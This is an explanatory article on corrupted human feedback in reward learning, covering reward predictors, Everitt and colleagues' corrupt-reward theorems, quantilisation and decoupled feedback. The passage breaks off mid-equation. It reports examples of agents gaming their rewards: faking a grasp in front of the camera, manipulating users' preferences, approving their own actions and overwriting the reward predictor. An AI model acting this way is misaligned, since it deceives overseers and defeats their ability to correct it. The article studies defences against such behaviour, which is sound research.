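# Corrupted human feedback in reward learning, and decoupled feedback as a remedy

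## How a reward predictor learns from people, and where the process can be corrupted

Reward learning trains an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. People judge samples of its behaviour, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system trains on the predictions as its reward. Chatbot developers and robotics researchers use the method. It works only as well as the judgements, which can be wrong. People misread what they see or rate carelessly, and the system in training can itself change what they see or how they answer. Since 2017, researchers have studied how such corrupted feedback misleads training and how to collect feedback that the system cannot corrupt as easily.

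### States, actions, policies and rewards

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates how reinforcement learning works. At every moment the flat it cleans is in some *state*, which might be the positions of the dirt and any obstacles, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The robot picks an *action*, such as rolling forward or switching on the brush, and the flat passes into a new state. The rule by which the robot picks actions is its *policy*. The robot also receives numbers called *rewards*, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many steps to make the total reward as high as possible. An *agent* is anything that learns this way, such as the robot or a language model, whose actions are pieces of text.

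What the agent learns then depends on where its rewards come from. A designer could write a formula for them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers how a hypothetical office-cleaning robot might respond to such formulas. If it earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision or cover a mess with something it cannot see through. If it earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the formula has no term for vases. The designer can add one, but a room holds many things that a robot could break, and listing them all may not be feasible.

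People can usually recognise a clean room even if they cannot define one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that relies on people recognising what they want without having to define it. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, which took one evaluator less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a formula for rewarding backflips by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip.

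An agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to watch and reward directly. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a *reward predictor*, which many papers call a reward model, on a modest number of human judgements and used it to supply a reward at every step. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues described this as a division of labour in which the predictor learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. They explicitly assumed that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Most of the trouble with corrupted feedback starts when the outcome turns out to be hard to judge.

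### Fitting the predictor to comparisons

The 2017 method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy towards higher predicted reward. In the second, the software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The third process refits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then trains on the updated rewards.

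A choice between two clips is not yet a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let the predictor assign a reward to each step, and write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the totals over clip A and clip B. The model then takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward predictor gives a total reward of 2 to clip A, in which the cleaning robot sweeps dust into its bin, and 1 to clip B, in which the robot drives around without sweeping. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between them matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between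 two ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training penalises the predictor after each comparison by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it gave A a probability of 0.73 and the person picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction, which raises B's predicted reward and lowers A's, is 2.7 times as strong as the opposite correction after a choice of A. Over many comparisons, the predictor's probabilities come to match the observed frequencies. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the best fit for that pair gives A a predicted reward 1 higher than B's.

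With 700 human comparisons per task, this nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues reproduce a more severe result from later Atari experiments. When a new agent trained against a frozen predictor, its predicted reward climbed while its actual game score collapsed.

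So the predictor has to keep learning while the agent acts, which is called *interactive reward learning*. This lets people correct the predictor's mistakes as the agent discovers them. But because people keep giving feedback while the agent acts in the same world, the agent can influence the feedback that determines its own rewards.

The basic method is still in use. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the Bradley-Terry version as the most common kind of reward model. Learning from human preferences is now one of several stages in training language models, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) sets out the same formula, but it argues that a bare choice between two clips is ambiguous and noisy, and proposes a richer kind of feedback. *Preference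 learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes language-model workflows in which developers now revisit the reward model repeatedly during training instead of fitting it once beforehand.

### From the world to the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the *true reward*, which is what the behaviour is worth to the people concerned, from the *observed reward*, which is the value the training signal gives it. The rest of the field relies on this distinction, which also applies to feedback. *Corruption* is any systematic mismatch between the true feedback and the feedback received, whatever the cause, including software bugs. *Tampering* is corruption caused by the agent's own actions, whether or not the agent intends it.

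For a map of where corruption can enter, the most useful source is Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a technical report that its authors later replaced with the work on reward tampering. They draw interactive reward learning as a causal chain. The world is in some state; a person sees part of it; the person forms a judgement and gives feedback; the feedback trains the predictor; the predictor issues a reward; the agent acts on the reward and so changes the world. Designers want the agent to earn reward in one way only, by improving the state of the world. But the agent's action can also reach the later links directly. Everitt and Hutter express this by wrapping each link in a corruption function. For the feedback $d_t$ at time $t$ the equation is

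$$d_t = C^{d}_{s_t a_t}\big(H_t(o^H_{1:t}, \dot u)\big).$$

Here $H_t$ is the person, $o^H_{1:t}$ is everything the person has seen so far, and $\dot u$ is what the person really wants. The function $C^d$ depends on the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. It normally returns the judgement unchanged, but for some actions in some states it returns something else.

In the best-known real case, the corruption occurred between the world and what the person saw. A robot in the 2017 experiments was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators couldn't judge depth well enough from the picture to tell the difference, and training reinforced the pose. Nobody had interfered with the evaluators or altered their answers. After somebody noticed the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to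 help evaluators judge distance, but this fixed only that camera view.

An agent can also corrupt feedback by influencing the person who gives it. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that invents a drug that makes people happy and ready to approve of anything, then gives its supervisor unlimited access to it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a more ordinary example, in which a digital assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the answers. The assistant may learn to shift the user's tastes over time towards things that are easier to provide, or to get the user into the habit of giving high marks. The user would still report their satisfaction quite accurately, but the assistant would have changed the satisfaction itself.

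The feedback itself can mislead even when the person is sober and sees everything. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". The predictor then records a preference for paper clips. A more sophisticated predictor would have accounted for the wording and learned nothing from the answer. They also describe a cruder attack, in which an AI that runs a city learns the residents' wishes through a web form, discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and starts approving its own actions.

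Everitt and Hutter call these cases *data corruption*. The term covers corruption of the feedback that trains the predictor, including influence on the people who give the feedback and on what they see. Grouping these cases makes sense because in each one the predictor learns the wrong thing from data that look normal.

Later in the process, the agent can bypass the feedback altogether. A household robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that replaces the reward predictor with one that always returns the maximum reward. Or it might change the reward after the predictor has computed it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and in principle an agent could use it to set its own score. In 2018, Leike and colleagues thought the existing examples of this kind were somewhat contrived,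 and expected that much would depend on how carefully engineers built the software.

The last link that can be corrupted is the agent's own observations, since in this model the predictor computes rewards from them. Everitt and Hutter describe a predictor that has learned from books that happiness is good but cannot tell a real smile from a fake one, so the agent persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on their face. People have some defence, because they can give feedback that the situation is bad, and the predictor will then lower the reward. They lose this defence once the agent controls the feedback channel, which is why data corruption gets most of the attention in this literature.

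### Four failures that are easy to confuse

A predictor can give wrong rewards for different reasons, and fixing one problem does little to fix another. To see the differences, suppose clip A again shows the robot sweeping dust into its bin, but clip B now shows it sweeping the dust under a rug. Suppose also that people who knew all the facts would choose A 73% of the time, so the true difference in reward is 1.

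Random noise is the mildest case. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers entirely at random, however obvious the right choice. Raters then choose clip A 0.9 × 73% + 5% of the time, or about 71%. A predictor fitted without accounting for the noise will estimate a difference of 0.89 instead of 1, which still ranks A higher. If the noise is included in the model, the predictor recovers the correct difference, and extra comparisons make the estimate more precise.

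More data does not correct systematic corruption. Suppose the camera does not show what is under the rug, and clip B looks quicker and tidier, so 73% of raters now choose B. The fitted difference is again 1, but in B's favour. Ten thousand more comparisons through the same camera will only narrow the uncertainty around this wrong value. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues explain that the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one, so averaging does not help. The predictor will also pass the usual test on comparisons held back from training, because it predicts the raters' answers very well.

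A predictor can also be too simple to represent what people want, even if every rating is accurate. Everitt and Hutter describe a designer who gives the predictor too few parameters for the sake of efficiency, so it remains a poor approximation however much data it gets. Sometimes the problem is that the predictor outputs a single score. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that preferences over complex things can run in a circle. If people prefer a thorough clean to a quick one, a quick one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a thorough one, the scores would have to satisfy $r_1 > r_2 > r_3 > r_1$, which is impossible. Even without circles, one number has to represent many qualities at once. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests reward models for language on six separate tasks, finds that they often do poorly at capturing several dimensions of preference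 together. A larger predictor, or one with a different kind of output, might fix that, but cleaner feedback would not.

Finally, in *overwriting the predictor*, the agent changes the predictor or its output directly rather than through the training data. Honest ratings and an excellent predictor don't help here, because the agent no longer receives the rewards they produced. Leike and colleagues argue that the software and hardware need stronger protection, since a more accurate predictor can be replaced as easily as a bad one. The terminology can be confusing because Leike and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues each use a single term, reward tampering or reward-function tampering, for interference with the feedback as well as with the code.

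Decoupled feedback is meant to counter corruption of the data by having people give feedback about a state or action other than the agent's current state or latest action. If a blocked camera in the kitchen spoils only the judgements people give while the robot is there, then judgements they give about the kitchen while the robot is elsewhere can still reveal a mess.

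## 2017: why reward alone cannot reveal that it is corrupt

A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading for as long as the robot stays there. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues used this example to ask whether an agent could work out from its rewards alone that some of them are false. They proved that in general it cannot. The agent can fail badly even when corruption is rare and the agent knows this.

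In the 2017 model, the agent receives a reward in each state, and that reward may be wrong. The model leaves out the reward predictor and the people who train it, but the same difficulty arises with human feedback whenever people judge a state only while the agent is in it.

### The corrupt reward model

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a *Markov decision process*, which combines states, actions and rewards with a rule for the probability of each next state. Everitt and colleagues add one component, a corruption function. In their *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the corruption function $C_s$ for that state turns it into the observed reward:

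$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is, while in a room with a working sensor it returns the true reward. The robot knows which room it is in and sees $\hat R(s)$, but it never sees $\dot R(s)$ or $C_s$.

The model also covers a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. In this game, the corruption function raises the reward for circling.

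Corruption in this model is permanent, so a state that gives a false reading always gives the same one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead studies an adversary that can replace any reward with an arbitrary value, but only with a small probability each time. Most readings from a state are then genuine, so repeated visits can expose the false ones.

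To measure how much an agent loses, Everitt and colleagues use *regret*. Write $G(\mu,\pi)$ for the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in world $\mu$. Its regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that world:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\mu,\pi') - G(\mu,\pi).$$

The agent knows only that its world belongs to some class of possible worlds, so the paper evaluates a policy by its worst-case regret over that class.

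### Two worlds with identical readings

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. The paper's *no-free-lunch theorem* then states that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that looks identical to the agent.

Take any world $\mu$ and build its mirror image $\mu^-$ by reversing both the true reward and the input to the corruption function:

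$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

A state worth 0.9 is now worth 0.1, but the new corruption function flips the 0.1 back to 0.9 before doing whatever the old one did. The observed reward therefore stays the same:

$$C^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

Since the agent sees the same states and readings in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so over $t$ steps

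$$G(\mu,\pi) + G(\mu^-,\pi) = t.$$

Now let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in $\mu$, and write $G$ for $G(\mu,\pi)$. The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is $M-G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t-m$, because the policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best there, and $\pi$ itself gets $t-G$. Its regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$. The two regrets add up to

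$$(M-G) + (G-m) = M-m,$$

so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M-m$ is the largest regret that any policy can have in $\mu$, applying the argument to the world where this gap is widest proves the theorem.

The robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes. Whichever it chooses, the reward for that choice may be false and the reward for the other true. When one option is worth 1 and the other 0, choosing by coin toss loses 0.5 per step on average, which is half the worst possible loss, and no amount of experience lets the robot guarantee a smaller loss.

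The theorem depends on a very permissive class of worlds. Alongside a house with perfect sensors, the class includes a house where every sensor reading is inverted, a case few engineers would worry about. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because once every corruption function is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. They use the result to argue that some assumption about the corruption is necessary, and then show that a fairly generous one is not enough.

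### Two corrupt states are enough

The generous assumption limits where corruption can occur. Designers have made some states safe from corruption, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and at most $q$ of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. The world is also easy for the agent, which can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes. Good states are plentiful too. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

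The paper considers two idealised Bayesian agents under these conditions. Each starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each world in the class, and updates it as it observes states and rewards. One agent maximises expected observed reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the readings only as evidence of true reward. If it concluded that the shower reading was probably false, it would stay out of the shower.

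One would expect the agent that seeks true reward to do well. Yet if two or more states can be corrupt, there are classes of worlds in which both agents have a worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of risky states. (The shorter conference version by Everitt and colleagues prints the number of all states instead, but the proof in the longer report gives the risky ones.)

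For example, suppose a house has ten rooms, all of them risky, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two readings are false. The agent visits every room. Its prior makes it wary of very high readings, so it settles in the room that reads 0.6. But the same ten readings could come from a world in which that room's true reward is only 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. That world has only two false readings and as many good rooms as the assumption requires. The agent would settle in the same room there and get 0.1 per step instead of 1, a regret of $1-1/10 = 0.9$.

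The general proof makes the same swap. Whichever state the agent comes to prefer, the class contains a world with identical readings in which that state has the lowest true reward, $1/n$, and the state with the lowest reading has true reward 1. If the agent prefers the state with the lowest reading, the proof works without corruption, because that reading can be true.

For the agent that seeks true reward, this argument relies on two properties of the prior. The prior must give every world in the class a probability above zero. In at least one world, a single state must also have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the agent has seen every reading. Some very uniform priors leave a tie, so the proof does not apply to them. The paper notes that almost all possible priors avoid this problem, except in trivial classes.

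The theorem is about the worst world in the class, which the agent may never encounter. An agent that seeks true reward already follows the best available policy according to its own prior, and if that prior is accurate, it may lose very little on average. Everitt and colleagues justify focusing on the worst case by noting that in the shower and boat race examples, the agent prefers exactly the corrupt states, which would be an odd coincidence if corruption were random. This argument is convincing for an agent that seeks observed reward, since inflated readings attract it, but less so for an agent whose prior already makes it avoid suspicious readings. However, the second kind of agent depends entirely on its prior being right, because it cannot use the readings to correct that prior.

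### Self-observing states

The swap works because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. The robot learns nothing in the kitchen about whether the shower reading is inflated. Safe states do not help either, because the robot learns only about the lab's reward from a reliable reading there.

Even a strict limit on corruption leaves the true rewards uncertain. Suppose the kitchen reads 0, the shower reads 1, and the robot knows that at most one reading is false. It can rule out a kitchen worth 1 and a shower worth 0, because both readings would then be false. But the readings could both be correct, both rooms could be worth 0, or both could be worth 1. Feedback about the shower received while the robot is elsewhere could help it distinguish between these possibilities.

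Without such feedback, a designer can still use readings from some states to check others by assuming something about the true reward. If the true reward changes only gradually between nearby states, a reading far above its neighbours looks suspicious. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The designer supplies a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states are assumed to differ by no more than the distance between them. The algorithm ranks states by how badly their readings break this rule, then marks them as corrupt, worst first, until the remaining readings satisfy it.

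The tests used two small grids where the true reward rose towards a goal, but a few tiles with a true reward of 6 showed 11. Ordinary training on the observed rewards achieved an average true reward of 48. Training with the algorithm achieved 64, as much as training on the true reward, but took about twice as many episodes. The algorithm needs a distance measure that suits the true reward, and every corrupt state has to break the rule more clearly than any uncorrupted one. It would miss corruption that raised the observed rewards smoothly across a whole region.

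### Choosing at random among high-reward states

Everitt and colleagues also offer a fallback for agents that can learn only from their rewards. The Bayesian agents fail because each settles on a single state, and that state's reward may be corrupt. A *quantilising* agent instead chooses at random among many states that appear to have high reward.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea for choosing actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her work, describes how an agent might start from the actions a human would be likely to take and choose at random from the best 10% of them. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it would be if the agent drew from the whole range, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. If the agent chooses from the best 1%, the limit is 100 times.

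The 2017 version applies this to states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. If the list contains $L$ states, at most $q$ of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The agent therefore has a chance of at least $1-q/L$ of picking an honest state, which is worth at least $\delta$. Because good states are plentiful, the list contains at least $(1-\delta)N$ of the $N$ states in the world. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the average regret is at most

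$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

Raising $\delta$ makes the honest states on the list better but also shortens the list, so corrupt states can take up more of it. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which gives a regret of at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

Suppose 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt. The threshold $\delta$ is then about 0.968, and the list contains at least 64 states. The agent gives up about 3% of the reward by accepting slightly worse states and risks another 3% because it might pick a corrupt one, so its regret is at most about 0.06. With 2,000 risky states, the Bayesian agents can have a regret of 0.9995.

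Acting at random improves a guarantee because it helps when the corrupt states are exactly where the agent would otherwise go. It would achieve nothing if those states were in random places. Everitt and colleagues compare it to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first means that no particular list is reliably slow.

The kind of randomness matters, though. Many learning algorithms already take random actions to explore. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, a random action will nearly always lead to the corrupt one. A quantilising agent instead chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one.

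The bound requires corrupt states to be much rarer than good ones, and the designer needs an upper limit on the number of corrupt states to set the best threshold. The agent must also be able to stay in a good state forever, which Everitt and colleagues admit is rarely possible outside toy problems. They describe a more general agent that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. This agent would first have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, so they offer it only for theoretical purposes. The guarantee is also weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards.

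They are more hopeful about the boat race. Going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning did, so an agent willing to give up that 20% could probably choose from a large range of winning policies.

### The 2017 experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. It took a random action 10% of the time. They also ran a softmax version, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

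| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. It observed an average reward of about 0.92 in all three settings but received almost no true reward. The quantilising agents did far better with two or four goals, but their results varied widely between runs because the agent committed to one tile in each run. The standard deviations in these two settings were between 0.32 and 0.45.

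The results with one goal are puzzling. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each should put the same tiles on the list: the goals and the corrupt tile. A uniform choice from that list would earn an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are fairly close to these averages. With one goal, the agent at δ = 0.8 earned about a ninth of the expected 0.45, and the paper does not explain why. The regret bound does not help explain this result, since it assumes that at least half the risky tiles are worth 0.5 or more.

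Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried harder tasks and used human demonstrations. The quantilising agents imitated only the demonstrations with the highest observed reward. They beat agents that fully optimised the observed reward in all three tasks (driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop, and video pinball). However, they did somewhat worse at driving and pinball than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. The strictest quantiliser, which used the top 1%, clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. Carey also proved that the guarantee allows the observed reward to overrate behaviour by any amount, but requires a limit on how much the reward underrates behaviour.

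### Correlation in place of a count of corrupt states

More recent methods also restrain the agent, but they do not require a limit on the number of corrupt states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and assume that observed and true reward are correlated over the states and actions it visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Their agent maximises observed reward minus a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy. The penalty must be larger when the correlation is weaker. They prove a lower bound on the resulting improvement in true reward.

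*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar caution to language models that generate several answers and return one that the reward model scores highly. Its algorithm adjusts how strongly the selection relies on the score, to reduce the damage from misleadingly high scores.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare the agent for the worst true reward that still has a correlation of $r$ with the observed one. They rescale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and the observed reward to have an average of 0. Let $E$ be the average observed reward of the new policy, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far its visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. The true reward then improves by at least

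$$rE-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}.$$

With a perfect correlation, $r=1$, the penalty disappears and the whole gain in observed reward is real. With $r=0.6$, only 0.6 of the observed gain counts, and the penalty has a weight of 0.8. The guarantee covers only policies that keep to states and actions the base policy sometimes visits, because the true reward anywhere else could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation.

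## 2017: how feedback about other states can recover the true reward

A quantilising agent limits the damage from false readings without finding out which readings are false. In the same 2017 work, Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that can get feedback about states other than the one they are in. If the house robot can learn about the shower while it is in the kitchen, a short circuit in the shower no longer corrupts everything it learns about showering. They proved that with enough of this feedback, an agent can work out the true reward of every state, however wrong the readings in the corrupt states are.

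### A table of readings

In the basic model, each state has one observed reward, and the agent sees it only there. With *decoupled feedback*, a reading depends on two states: the *vantage state* $s$, where the agent is when it receives the feedback, and the state $s'$ that the feedback is about. Write the reading as $\hat R_s(s')$. At each step, an agent in state $s$ receives a pair

$$\big(s',\ \hat R_s(s')\big),$$

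where $s'$ is a random state, possibly the agent's own. A robot in the hall might receive (kitchen, 0.8) at one step and (shower, 0) at the next. If the hall offers no feedback about some state, the reading is blank, which Everitt and colleagues write as #.

The readings form a table with a row for each vantage state and a column for each state being judged. The true reward $\dot R(s')$ depends only on the column, since the kitchen is worth the same wherever the robot is when it gets the reading. A vantage state is corrupt if any reading in its row is wrong, and uncorrupted otherwise, even if some entries are blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets readings only about the state it is in, so only the diagonal is filled.

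An *observation graph* shows which readings are available. Each state is a dot, and an arrow runs from $s$ to $s'$ if the agent can learn about $s'$ while it is in $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has only one arrow, which leads back to itself. Decoupled feedback adds arrows between dots. If five arrows lead to the shower, the robot can learn about it from five states, and a faulty sensor in one of them spoils only one of the five readings.

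Extra readings alone do not overcome the no-free-lunch theorem, because a world where all the vantage states are wrong in a consistent way can look exactly like one without corruption. Everitt and colleagues therefore keep their earlier assumption that at most $q$ states outside the safe ones are corrupt. This assumption is much more useful when feedback can describe other states, because reliable readings taken in the lab can cover the whole house.

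### Two rooms and at most one fault

In the earlier example, the robot reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one room is corrupt. Ordinary rewards left it with three possibilities. In this version, the robot receives readings about both rooms while in each room, and the two sets of readings match. The pairs below give the kitchen first and the shower second.

| Feedback | Readings in the kitchen | Readings in the shower | Possible true rewards |
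|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the true rewards were anything other than 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, both rows would contain an error and both rooms would be corrupt. The robot knows that at most one room is corrupt, so it can conclude that these are the true rewards.

The readings happened to match. Suppose instead that the robot receives (0, 0) in the kitchen and (0, 1) in the shower. One of the rooms must be corrupt, but the robot cannot tell which. The kitchen must be worth 0, since both pairs agree on it and at least one pair is uncorrupted. The shower could be worth 0 or 1, and a reading about it in a third room would break the tie.

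The same reasoning works for any $q$. If $q+1$ vantage states give the same reading about a state, that reading is true, because at most $q$ of them can be wrong. With $2q$ vantage states, the agent may get $q+1$ matching readings, as it did in the table, but it may also get an even split. With $2q+1$, it always gets enough matching readings, because at least $q+1$ of the readings are true.

### The learnability theorem

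Let $V(s')$ be the set of vantage states in which the agent can learn about $s'$. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time and that corruption stays within the limit. It also requires one of two things for every state $s'$:

- $V(s')$ contains a safe state, or
- $V(s')$ contains more than $2q$ states.

Some policy then learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps.

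The proof, which Everitt and colleagues call elementary, has two parts. The first shows how to identify the true rewards from a complete table. If the agent has a reading about $s'$ from a safe state, it uses that reading; otherwise, it takes the majority reading in the column for $s'$. Suppose at most two rooms are corrupt and the readings about the shower in five rooms are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The majority reading is 0, which must be correct because at least one of the three rooms that gave it is not corrupt. The second part shows that the agent can complete the table by visiting every state often enough.

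This solves the problem in the ten-room house, where two different worlds gave identical readings. If every room gives feedback about every other room, the agent can tell the two worlds apart. At most two rooms are corrupt, so in the world where the agent's chosen room is worth only 0.1, at least eight rooms would give a reading of 0.1 for it.

The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could identify corrupt states one by one and exclude them from later votes. Suppose again that at most one room is corrupt, and that the bathroom's reading about the kitchen is outvoted two to one. The bathroom must then be the corrupt room, so the robot can trust a single reading from any other room, even about states that it can observe from only two places.

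### How long learning takes

The policy in the proof moves at random until it has seen every entry in the table. Let $N$ be the number of states, $K$ the number of actions, and $D$ the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the best route.

An agent that takes the best route to a state $s$ arrives within $2D$ steps at least half the time, since otherwise the average journey would take longer than $D$. Random actions match the best route for $2D$ steps in a row with a probability of at least $1/K^{2D}$. Each stretch of $2D$ steps therefore has a chance of at least $1/(2K^{2D})$ of reaching $s$, so the expected wait is at most $4DK^{2D}$. On each visit, the feedback concerns a given state $s'$ with probability $1/N$, which multiplies the wait by $N$. The table has $N^2$ entries, and adding up their waits gives a total of at most

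$$4\,D\,K^{2D}\,N^3 .$$

With three rooms and three actions, each leading directly to one of the rooms, $D=1$ and the bound is 4 × 9 × 27 = 972 steps. The robot would need only about 25 on average, because it receives one of the nine entries at random at every step. The gap widens quickly. For ten rooms, four actions and $D=5$, the bound is about 21 billion steps, or roughly 660 years at one step per second. A robot that knew the layout and could wait in each room would need about 340 steps. It would spend about 29 in each room to receive feedback about all ten, plus at most 45 walking between rooms.

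The bound is so loose partly because it adds up waits that overlap, and partly because the policy never uses what it has learned about the layout. It is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that learning ends, but it gives no useful estimate of how much feedback a real system would need.

Random questions are also wasteful even for a robot that plans its route, because many concern states it has no reason to enter. Partly for this reason, Uesato and colleagues later kept the feedback on the agent's current state and decoupled only the action. Mancuso and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way to choose questions for a supervisor who can give the true reward of any state but whose time is scarce. It assumes that the true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them. If the agent trusts a reward of 7 at distance 1 from a suspect state and a reward of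 8 at distance 3, the suspect state's true reward must be between 6 and 8. Adding up the widths of such ranges along the agent's route gives an upper limit on its regret, and the best question is the one that lowers this limit most.

### From true rewards to good behaviour

The second theorem is about how well the Bayesian agent from the last section that maximises expected true reward performs when the true rewards can be learned. With ordinary feedback, its worst-case regret could be close to 1 per step forever, but under the conditions of the learnability theorem, its average regret per step falls towards zero as the number of steps $t$ grows.

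The proof first constructs another policy that does well. This policy wanders until it knows the true rewards and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning how actions change the state. Wandering costs at most a fixed amount $W$, the bound on learning time, since no agent can lose more than 1 per step. The total regret of the two phases is at most

$$B(t) = W + c\,D\,N\sqrt{t\,K\log t} + \sqrt{t},$$

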